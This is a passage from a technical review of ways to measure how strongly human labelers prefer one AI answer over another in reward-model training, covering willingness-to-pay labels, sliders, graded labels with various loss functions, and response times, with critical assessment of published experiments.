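Choices between lotteries can reveal the exact ratio between the values a labeler places on two improvements. Skalse and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that such choices determine the total reward of each course of behavior, apart from its zero point and unit. In the medical example, the labeler could choose between getting the better style for certain and getting the corrected advice with probability p. The developer varies p until the labeler has no preference. If the better style is worth 0.2 and the corrected advice is worth 100, that happens at p = 0.2%. A labeler who treats 0.2% and 2%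 as about the same would misstate the ratio by a factor of ten. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery choices to future work, as well as a version in which labelers divide a fixed budget.

### Asking for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers for their willingness to pay (WTP). The labeler sees a prompt with its answers, moves the preferred answer to the top and types a number. The instructions define this number as the most the labeler would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

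Some labelers answered a different question, in which they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Linguists have long used a similar technique called magnitude estimation. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a study in which people chose their own scale and judged every item against a fixed comparison item. The final dataset includes numbers from both questions.

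To train a reward model on WTP, Whitfill and Slocum replace the log loss with a squared error:

loss = (r_preferred − r_other − WTP)².

The loss is zero when the reward gap equals the stated amount and rises if the gap is too small or too large. With enough similar comparisons, minimizing squared error brings the learned gap close to the average stated amount, so errors in the amounts cancel if they average to zero. Errors in one direction shift the learned gap, and a few extreme answers have a large effect. If four people say $1 and a fifth says $96, the learned gap is $20.

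Cardinal DPO (CDPO) applies the same idea without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward, where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the model being trained and the starting model. CDPO trains the gap between two answers' rewards to match the WTP. At the start of training, every gap is zero and DPO pushes equally hard on every comparison. CDPO instead pushes in proportion to the stated amount, which is 500 times as hard for an improvement worth 100 as for one worth 0.2. CDPO also narrows any gap that exceeds the stated amount, which stops a low-value improvement from taking up more and more of the training.

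Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough willingness-to-pay data, the reward model matches the developer's true utility up to its unit and a constant for each prompt. The feasible model with the highest total reward is then the one the developer most prefers. The proof requires utility to be linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however much the labeler has already offered. That is reasonable for small sums, but less so for large ones. If a labeler would pay $1 for better style and values the corrected medical advice 500 times as much, they would have to offer $500 for it, and someone on an ordinary wage might stop at $50. The safer model would still win in this example, but in a closer trade-off the low offer could lead the developer to choose the wrong model. Amounts also depend on income, which matters when a developer pools labels from several people.

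Developers may not need a number for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which asking each voter a few numerical questions keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed limit, however many strategies there are. The number of questions per voter grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Here the voters are prompts, so developers would still need numbers for all kinds of prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people could provide these by flagging especially poor answers or stating the size of some preferences. They leave open how to design such questions so that the replies track true utility.

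### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum released their data as CardinalPrefs, a set of over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, some of them undergraduates and others freelancers with experience labeling for language models. Asking for an amount added only 6–10% to the time per item, because labelers spend most of their time reading the answers. If the amounts are any good, they are worth the extra time.

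It is less clear how good the numbers are. Each training item has only one labeler, so the data can't show how much people differ on the same item. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement. The bonuses discourage careless work, but they also reward labelers for guessing what the others would say instead of reporting their own preferences.

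Nobody paid the stated amounts, and people tend to name larger sums when the payment is imaginary, an effect called hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and imaginary payments gave broadly similar results. If the inflation were the same for every item, it would do no harm, since training needs only relative amounts. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry rewards, so that β would mean the same thing for both methods.

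### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum ran the experiment closest to the theorem without training a language model. They defined two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge each model as a whole. Labelers compared the answers to each prompt, stated a WTP for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used the labelers' judgments of individual prompts to choose a mixture of the two models. A method was right if it gave more weight to a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

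CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods chose the same model in 353 cases, so the amounts made no difference 88% of the time. In the 48 cases where they differed, CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both methods count as right when the labeler has no overall preference, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right in 32 and DPO in 4.

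This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information about trade-offs between prompts, but weaker evidence that they measure utility accurately. The same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached their verdict by adding up the amounts they had just typed. The 7-point advantage is also probably somewhat too high, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the design and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

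In the second experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with simulated labels. They treated a reward model's scores for pairs of UltraFeedback answers as the true preferences. CDPO used the exact gap between the two scores, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. CDPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. The two methods ranked pairs with small gaps about equally well, but CDPO was better at ranking pairs with large gaps.

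The comparison put DPO at a greater disadvantage than real data would. If labelers followed the Bradley–Terry model, DPO could estimate the reward gaps from how often labelers chose wrongly across many similar pairs. The simulated labels contained no mistakes, so a gap of 0.1 produced the same label as a gap of 10. Adding mistakes would also have given DPO some wrong labels, so it is hard to say how far the 50% would fall. CDPO had a further advantage because it trained on exact values of the reward used to measure success.

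Whitfill and Slocum report that CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. They conclude that numbers would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels. The step counts support a figure of about a seventh, and only if people could state how much better one response is than another as precisely as a reward model computes it.

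The third experiment used the same training procedure with the human labels from CardinalPrefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
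| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO got no more pairs right overall but did better on those that mattered more and worse on style. These figures are weak evidence, though. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so neither method had learned much about how to rank new answers. The style results equal 6/9 and 5/9, which suggests that the test included few style pairs. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, has 500 prompts, so a difference of 2.1 percentage points is about ten prompts.

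The results also depend heavily on the KL weight β, which is 0.1 in the table. With β = 0.01, CDPO favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With β = 0.25, both favored it only 34% of the time, well below chance. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at all three settings, which is some support for the method, but changing β affected the scores more than changing the method did.

The medical example explains why preference strength could matter for safety, but Whitfill and Slocum did not test whether WTP data make a model safer, such as by making it more likely to refuse dangerous requests or avoid harmful medical advice. Their closest measure was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. DPO scored 33.3% and CDPO scored 33.7%.

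### Sliders and rating scales

Researchers can use a slider to collect numbers without mentioning money. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the replies. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the score from 1 to 100 was hidden so that particular numbers would not influence them. A scale with fixed ends compresses large differences. If clumsy style lowers an answer's rating by 5 points, dangerous advice can lower it by at most 99, or about 20 times as much. With amounts of money, a person could give a figure for the dangerous advice that is 500 times the figure for the clumsy style.

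Numerical scores are hard to calibrate and are biased by the order in which people see the examples, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). One compromise between scores and comparisons is to show people two options side by side and have them use a slider to record how much better one is.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested this compromise on robots in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. They assumed that a person's reward for a robot's path is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, and that the robot has to learn the weights. A choice between two paths shows only which has the higher reward, which rules out some of the possible weights. If the person leaves a slider short of either end, its position also shows the size of the difference, as a fraction of the smallest difference that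 would make them push it all the way. This threshold varies between people, so the robot estimates it for each user along with the weights. Wilde and colleagues prove that without noise, the worst-case error is never larger with the slider than with choices.

In a driving simulation, the learned weights were scored on how closely they matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen to be informative, the slider scored 0.86, and choices that allowed "about equal" as a reply scored 0.77. The difference in the resulting behavior was smaller, with the slider reaching 100% of the best possible reward and the choices 97%.

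They then asked two groups, of 18 and 14 people, to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink. After ten questions, the slider-trained model was significantly better at predicting each person's answers to new questions, though these also used sliders, which may have favored it. Participants also watched the path the robot had learned and rated how well it fitted their preferences. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. The robot had only 120 paths to choose from, so it could often find a good one without knowing the weights precisely. Participants found choices slightly easier than the slider and no less expressive. Their slider positions were also much noisier than those in the simulation. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, compared with 0.1 for the simulated drivers.

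A slider left near the middle is ambiguous, because the person may find the options equally good or be unable to tell which is better. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes two sliders for each answer, one for support and one for opposition, which together can't exceed 100%. The interface displays the remainder as hesitation. An annotator with balanced views might enter 40% and 40%, which leaves 20%, while an unsure one might enter 30% and 20%, which leaves 50%. A developer could then give less weight to hesitant judgments without treating them as weak preferences.

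## Graded labels and ratings in reward model training

Graded labels are a compromise between choosing the better answer and measuring preference strength as a number. An annotator marks one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than another, or rates each answer separately on a short scale. Such labels are easy to collect, but their wording only establishes their order. "Much better" could mean a preference three times as strong as "slightly better", or thirty times as strong. A training method that uses grades has to assume how far apart they are or estimate it from the data.

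### What a grade records

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran the first direct comparison of grades and ratings for the same answers. Annotators working for Nvidia rated each of two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then graded their preference between the two from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Three to five annotators graded most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three grades were far apart or the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

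The guidelines tied each grade to a type of flaw. Annotators could choose "slightly better" only if the two answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied if one answer was correct and the other wrong, or if only one followed the instructions. A correct answer would therefore get the top grade over one with a wrong drug dose, but also over a history answer with a wrong date. The grades separate dangerous advice from a spelling error, which a count of choices can fail to do, but they can't record any difference larger than "much better".

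Grades and ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between a pair's grade and the difference between its two helpfulness ratings. But annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. A five-step rating is too coarse to capture many of the small differences people notice when comparing answers side by side.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

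The simplest way to use a grade is to treat it as a number, m, and insert it into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Writing "gap" for the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, the main versions are

plain loss = log(1 + exp(−gap))

margin loss = log(1 + exp(−(gap − m)))

scaled loss = m × log(1 + exp(−gap)).

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2 and tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as including each "much better" pair in the data three times.

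Suppose annotators grade a pair "much better", so m is 3, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly but predicts a gap of only 1. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is log(1 + exp(2)) = 2.13, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a high margin loss on a correct prediction could lead training away from it. This is doubtful, because training responds to the slope of the loss rather than its height. Here the margin loss falls by 0.88 for each unit that the gap widens and the scaled loss by 0.81, so both widen the gap at almost the same rate, though the rates differ more at other points.

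| Predicted gap for a "much better" pair | Margin loss | Slope of margin loss | Scaled loss | Slope of scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 2.86 |

The margin loss keeps widening the reward gap between answers that are already in the right order, while the scaled loss gives the most weight to serious mistakes. Neither loss sets a target size for the gap. Even when annotators agree that one answer is only slightly better, both losses keep falling as the gap grows and are close to zero at a gap of 10.

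A soft label does set a target. The developer assigns each grade a probability p that a person would choose the better answer, and the loss becomes

p × log(1 + exp(−gap)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + exp(gap)),

which is lowest when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* traces this method to Apple's language models and gives 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% as example values for four grades. These correspond to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Whoever picks the percentages has decided that the top grade is worth almost five times as much as the bottom one.

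The choice of loss can decide which answer a reward model scores higher when people disagree. Suppose seven of ten people call answer A slightly better and the other three call answer B much better. A reward model trained on all ten labels learns the following gaps between the two answers' scores.

| Loss | Learned reward of A minus B |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 |
| Margin, with m = 1 and 3 | 1.31 |
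| Soft label, with p = 75% and 95% | 0.16 |
| Scaled, with m = 1 and 3 | −0.25 |

Under the scaled loss, three people with a weight of 3 outvote seven with a weight of 1. The margin loss instead helps the majority. Its slope never exceeds 1 for any label, so three people can't outweigh seven however large their margin is, and the majority's margin widens the gap in A's favor. Adopting margins to give intense preferences more influence would therefore have the opposite effect in this case.

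The way annotators' grades are combined can determine which answer is marked as better before any loss is applied. On Nvidia's scale, negative grades favor the first answer and positive grades favor the second. If five annotators grade a pair 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, the average is −0.6, which favors the first answer. The HelpSteer2-Preference procedure uses only the three most similar grades, which are the 1s, so the pair enters training as "slightly better" for the second answer.

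### Rating each answer separately

With ratings, a developer can skip comparisons and train the reward model to predict the rating itself:

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)².

A reward model trained on ratings gives scores that can be interpreted individually. On Nvidia's scale, 4 is a perfectly helpful answer and 0 an unhelpful one, whatever the prompt, so a developer can use the scores to filter training data, for example by keeping only answers that score above 3. Rewards learned from comparisons can't be used this way. For one set of test answers, the best comparison-trained model that Wang and colleagues built gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a score of −15 was equally likely to belong to a preferred or a rejected answer.

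Ratings supply a zero point, which comparisons within one prompt leave undetermined, provided that annotators use the scale the same way for every prompt. But they still limit how large a difference annotators can record, since two answers can be at most 4 points apart. A confused but harmless answer and a dangerously wrong one can both score 0.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to produce ratings using only comparisons. For each answer, the model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9, and the reward is the average rating. Training maximizes the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 4, while the rejected answer is certain to get a 7. The chosen answer wins 60% of the time but has the lower average,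 6.4 against 7. The model can therefore represent an answer that most people prefer but that is worse on average, although comparisons alone can't show when this is the case.

An optional second kind of label ties the ratings to absolute quality. Annotators mark each answer as good, normal or bad, and training shifts probability toward ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. A strict version would not reward moving the ratings of a good answer and a bad one further apart within their ranges, because every "good" rating is already higher than every "bad" one. The method therefore widens the permitted region so that raising the chosen answer's rating or lowering the rejected one's still improves the loss.

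### Learning the boundaries between grades

Margins, weights and soft-label percentages all come from the developer's judgment. *Beyond Binary Preferences* estimates the corresponding quantities from the data, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that annotators perceive the reward gap with some noise and report a grade according to where it falls between a set of thresholds. With thresholds t₁, t₂ and t₃ for "slightly better", "better" and "much better",

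P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − t_k))).

The chance of exactly "better" is the chance of "better" or higher minus the chance of "much better". Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the annotators' grades as probable as possible. The symmetric version places the thresholds for preferring the second answer at −t₁, −t₂ and −t₃, so training learns three thresholds instead of six.

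Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 1, the chance of a "much better" label is 12%, and the loss is 2.13. This equals the margin loss from the earlier example because the two formulas are identical for the top grade, except that ordinal regression learns the threshold. For lower grades they differ, because ordinal regression penalizes gaps that are too wide as well as gaps that are too narrow. If annotators call a pair "slightly better" and the model predicts a gap of 5, the ordinal loss is 4.0 and the margin loss is only 0.02.

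Graded labels partly solve the problem of choice sharpness, since people who pick the correctly spelled answer as often as the safe medical answer can still grade the two preferences differently. But the learned reward gaps can measure preference intensity only if annotators draw the line between grades at the same difference in utility for every topic.

The method also needs an artificial limit on the size of its rewards and thresholds. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if every training pair falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would therefore keep increasing them forever, so the method adds a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also limits the rewards.

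### What finer grades add in theory

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, interpret a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer an answer. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would choose that answer. Their central assumption is that these estimates average out to the true share, much as the mean of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was one pound off in a contest Francis Galton described in 1907.

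Under this assumption, finer grades reduce noise in the labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also report a tie, worth 0.5, the labels could be 60% ones and 40% ties, which has the same average but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase a reward model's capacity to fit noise in its training data, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that the model will perform well on new pairs.

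They also prove that the average loss is the same for either kind of label, so with unlimited data, grades and yes-or-no choices would lead to the same reward model. In this theory, grades only reduce the amount of data needed, and they measure how much people agree, not how strongly they feel. In the example with seven mild supporters of A and three strong supporters of B, all ten people should report that A is "slightly better", including the three who strongly prefer B.

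Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two small models, with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, using labels simulated by a larger reward model. They scored the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is how often a reward model ranks the two correctly. The smaller model scored 76.7% with yes-or-no labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with exact probabilities. Most of the gain came from adding a tie. The larger model scored 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%. The simulated labels satisfied the theory's central assumption by construction, so these results show how much grades could help if annotators estimated public opinion without bias.

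### Results on reward model benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used human labels and a much larger starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained reward models on grades and ratings separately, and trained others on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons.

| Loss for comparisons | RewardBench, comparisons only | RewardBench, ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| None (ratings regression only) | – | 93.0 |
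| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

They concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses the strength information. The table is consistent with this, since the scaled loss came within 0.3 points of ratings regression. But the margin loss also uses this information, and overall it did no better than the plain loss, which ignores it. It scored 4 points higher than the plain loss on safety prompts and 3 points lower on mathematics and coding. The safety advantage nearly vanished when training began with ratings.

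These differences are small. The scaled loss's lead of 1.2 points would be about 36 prompts if all prompts counted equally, and for every method the team reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score. Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss, since keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the best combination's score from 93.7 to 92.7.

Meta stopped using the margin for Llama 3 but still collected four grades of preference strength. Liu and colleagues report that Meta merged the top two grades and discarded pairs with the bottom two. This amounts to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so strength still determined which pairs the model learned from. Nvidia kept the scale from −3 to 3 for HelpSteer3, its 2025 dataset, which covers a wider range of tasks and languages.

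*Beyond Binary Preferences* used both Nvidia datasets to compare learned thresholds with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The experiments covered three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) and two tests (RewardBench and RM-Bench), for a total of twelve comparisons. The table averages the published scores over the six pairings of model and dataset. The "all-threshold" variant adds up a separate penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the gap.

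| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds won three of the six comparisons on HelpSteer2 and four of the six on HelpSteer3. Their average lead over the best older loss was 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench. The table has no row for the plain loss, so it can't show whether grades helped at all.

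Each result comes from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much such runs vary. The team shifted some or all of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down one step at random and retrained the symmetric model. RewardBench scores ranged from 80.8 to 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original grades, and the highest score came from shifting every grade. The paper presents this as robustness to annotators' errors. The scores also suggest that the exact grade has little effect on whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, and that differences of a few points between methods could be due to chance.

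A separate test on HelpSteer2 with the Llama model did include the plain loss. Plain Bradley–Terry misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and symmetric thresholds misranked 282, or 35% fewer. The average amount by which the worse answer's reward exceeded the better one's in these errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes this 87% reduction as evidence that the model makes its mistakes with low confidence.

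The 87% figure is much weaker evidence than the 35% figure because the paper does not put the two sets of rewards on a common scale. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would shrink its average error by 87% without changing any ranking. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, typically between about −2 and 2 in a related run, while the plain loss has no such limit. Overfitting could also have widened the difference. Wang and colleagues found that comparison losses overfit after one pass through this data. The later experiments used eight passes, although the team selected checkpoints by validation accuracy. A fair test would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

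Learned thresholds have a clearer advantage in predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. When the team fitted thresholds to a finished margin-trained model, it predicted the exact grade 16% of the time and came within one step 49% of the time. Random guessing among seven grades would be right 14% of the time, so the margin-trained model's reward gaps contained little information about how strongly annotators preferred one answer over another on new prompts.

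Absolute quality labels have had mixed results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that marking answers as good, normal or bad raised accuracy on tasks with checkable solutions by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes, but lowered RewardBench scores at all four. Most of these labels came from GPT-4o, and the paper attributes the lower scores to label noise. A second experiment combined six human experts' labels on role-playing conversations with unlabeled general comparisons. The plain loss scored 66.3, a scaled loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10 scored 67.9, and the rating model scored 68.1 without the quality labels and 70.2 with them. Careful human labels seem to help, although part of this test measured how well each model recovered the same three categories.

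### Effects on the trained AI model

These benchmarks all measure how often a reward model ranks answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, which is where grades should matter most, and a reward model can improve these gaps without ranking any more pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues' study is the only one of the four that also trained an AI model and tested its answers.

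They first built the plain, margin and scaled losses into DPO, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then trained the same starting model with their best reward model, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. That reward model combined ratings with the scaled loss, and an adjustment to its weights had raised its RewardBench score to 94.1.

| Training | Arena-Hard score |
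|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain loss | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin loss | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 52.9 |
| PPO | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 |

The three DPO scores differ by 0.3 points, and each has a margin of error of almost 3 points. All three are slightly below the starting model's score. On two other tests of helpfulness, DPO improved on the starting model, but the choice of loss again made little difference. On AlpacaEval, for example, the three scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, up from 38.1.

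Changing the algorithm had a far larger effect. With REINFORCE, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compared with the average of the other three. PPO scored 26 points lower with the same reward model. The 85.0 score warrants some caution because GPT-4 judged the answers and REINFORCE made the model's answers 27% longer on another test.

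Wang and colleagues never repeated their PPO or REINFORCE runs with a reward model trained on the same pairs using the plain loss, so it is unknown how much of REINFORCE's score depends on the graded labels. The nearest comparison is a PPO run that used an older reward model trained on ratings. That run scored 49.3, compared with 58.6 for PPO with the newer reward model, but the older reward model had a different starting model and the run had one round of training instead of two.

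## Response times and annotator agreement as signs of strength

Asking annotators for grades or amounts of money adds a question to every comparison, but developers may already have other evidence of preference strength. Labeling software can record how long each choice took, and some datasets contain several people's choices for the same pair. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer, and to agree more when one answer is much better. But reading speed, caution and the difficulty of the subject also affect these signals.

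### Why a quick choice may signal a strong preference

Psychologists explain the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gradually accumulates evidence for one of two options. The evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate v, which is the person's utility for option A minus their utility for option B. Random noise also pushes it up or down. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a boundary at a, and B if it reaches −a. A cautious person has a larger a, so they take longer and choose more consistently.

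With noise of variance 1 per unit of time, the chance of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of 2av, so choice sharpness s equals 2a.

Response times supply a second equation. Let c be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B. The evidence at the moment of decision is then a × c, because it has just reached one of the boundaries. The noise averages to zero, so the average final evidence also equals v times the average decision time. Therefore

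a × average c = v × average time,

average c / average time = v/a.

This ratio is linear in the utility gap, while the choice rate levels off near 100%. In the table, a = 1, and the last column compares the number of decisions needed to estimate v equally precisely with and without response times, using variance formulas from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

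| Rate v | Chance of choosing A | Average time | Decisions needed without times, relative to with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.17 | 6,800 |

At rates of 3 and 6, people choose A almost every time, so their choices look the same. But they decide twice as fast at a rate of 6. In this model, response times help most when the gap is large, which is when choices reveal the least about its size.

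Differences in caution make it harder to compare preference strength between people. Suppose two people both have a utility gap of 1, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other, who is more cautious, has a boundary of 2. The cautious person takes 1.93 units of time instead of 0.76 and chooses A 98% of the time instead of 88%. These choices imply a reward gap of 4, against 2 for the other person, so the cautious person seems to care twice as much, but their ratio of choice to time is 0.5, against 1, which makes them seem to care half as much. Multiplying the two estimates and halving the result gives the square of the utility gap, v², which is 1 for both people. Choices and times together can therefore separate preference strength from caution, which choices alone can't do.

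Response times can't separate preference strength from how easily someone notices a difference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that psychologists often set v, the rate at which evidence accumulates, to the utility gap multiplied by a sensitivity parameter. Evidence can therefore accumulate faster for an obvious spelling error than for a wrong drug dose that is hard to notice. Response times would then make the preference about the spelling error look stronger, as choice rates do.

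### Simulated and human evidence

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, study a system that asks one person a series of questions and must find their favorite option within a fixed total time. They assume that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Their method divides the average choice by the average response time for each question and fits the weights to these ratios by linear regression. They prove that the information in choices alone vanishes quickly as preferences get stronger, while the information in choices and response times together declines much more slowly. For weak preferences, the theory doesn't settle which method is better, but in simulations response times added little and did no harm.

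They then used three datasets of real choices and response times. In one, 31 people decided whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a reference snack, answering each question ten times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new choices and response times from the fitted models. Adding response times to the choice data consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong option. This does not test whether real people follow the model, because the simulated participants were built to follow it.

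RLHF poses a further problem, because labelers usually compare each pair of answers only once and there is no average time to divide by. A second model can predict the average time from the content of the pair, but errors in that prediction distort the reward. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that largely cancels these errors:

loss = (c − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Here T is the observed time, t is the predicted average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r is the gap that training adjusts. Suppose the true gap is 3 and the true average time is 0.33, but the second model predicts 0.30. Dividing the average choice by 0.30 gives a gap of 3.32. With a first estimate of 2.7, the new loss gives 3.03. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀, so it is small when both are fairly accurate.

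For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. They confirmed the advantage in simulations, including one with images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between AI-generated pictures. For this experiment, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and simulated both the choices and the response times. This experiment shows that the loss can train a neural network on realistic images, but it provides no evidence about human response times.

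Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, provide some evidence from real response times. They wanted a model to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer, with a single layer of linear attention, can fail at this if it sees only choices, even with unlimited examples. The model has to use one fixed linear formula to convert a summary of the choices into the person's preferences, but the true relationship is curved. Response times make the relationship linear, so a fixed formula can work.

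Sun, Xu and Wei claim more than they prove when they describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the new person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the failure comes from the simplified transformer rather than from a lack of information in the choices.

They also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated data and on real choices between food gambles. In the real dataset, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. The table shows how often GPT-2 predicted choices correctly. For the food gambles, it had seen 16 earlier choices.

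| Data | People tested | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Similar to training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | Different from training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food gambles | Similar to training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food gambles | Different from training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain of 7.4 points for new participants suggests that real response times contain useful information about preferences. The study was small, though, and looked at quick decisions about familiar foods. Li and colleagues' fitted models have an average boundary of 1.1 for the snacks and 1.4 for the gambles. With these boundaries, even someone with no preference would take only 1.2 or 2.1 seconds on average to decide, plus less than a second to take in the options. Reading two long chatbot answers takes far more time, and small variations in reading speed could hide a difference of a second or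 two.

### How ResponseRank works

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for signals that may be unreliable. They assume only that, among comparisons made under similar conditions, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method doesn't convert a response time into a utility gap.

The method first sorts the comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing. For response times, each group contains one annotator's choices, so that a fast reader doesn't seem to have stronger preferences than a slow one. The method then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It uses only the order, so a coffee break that turns a 40-second response into a 10-minute one can at most move that comparison to the bottom of its group.

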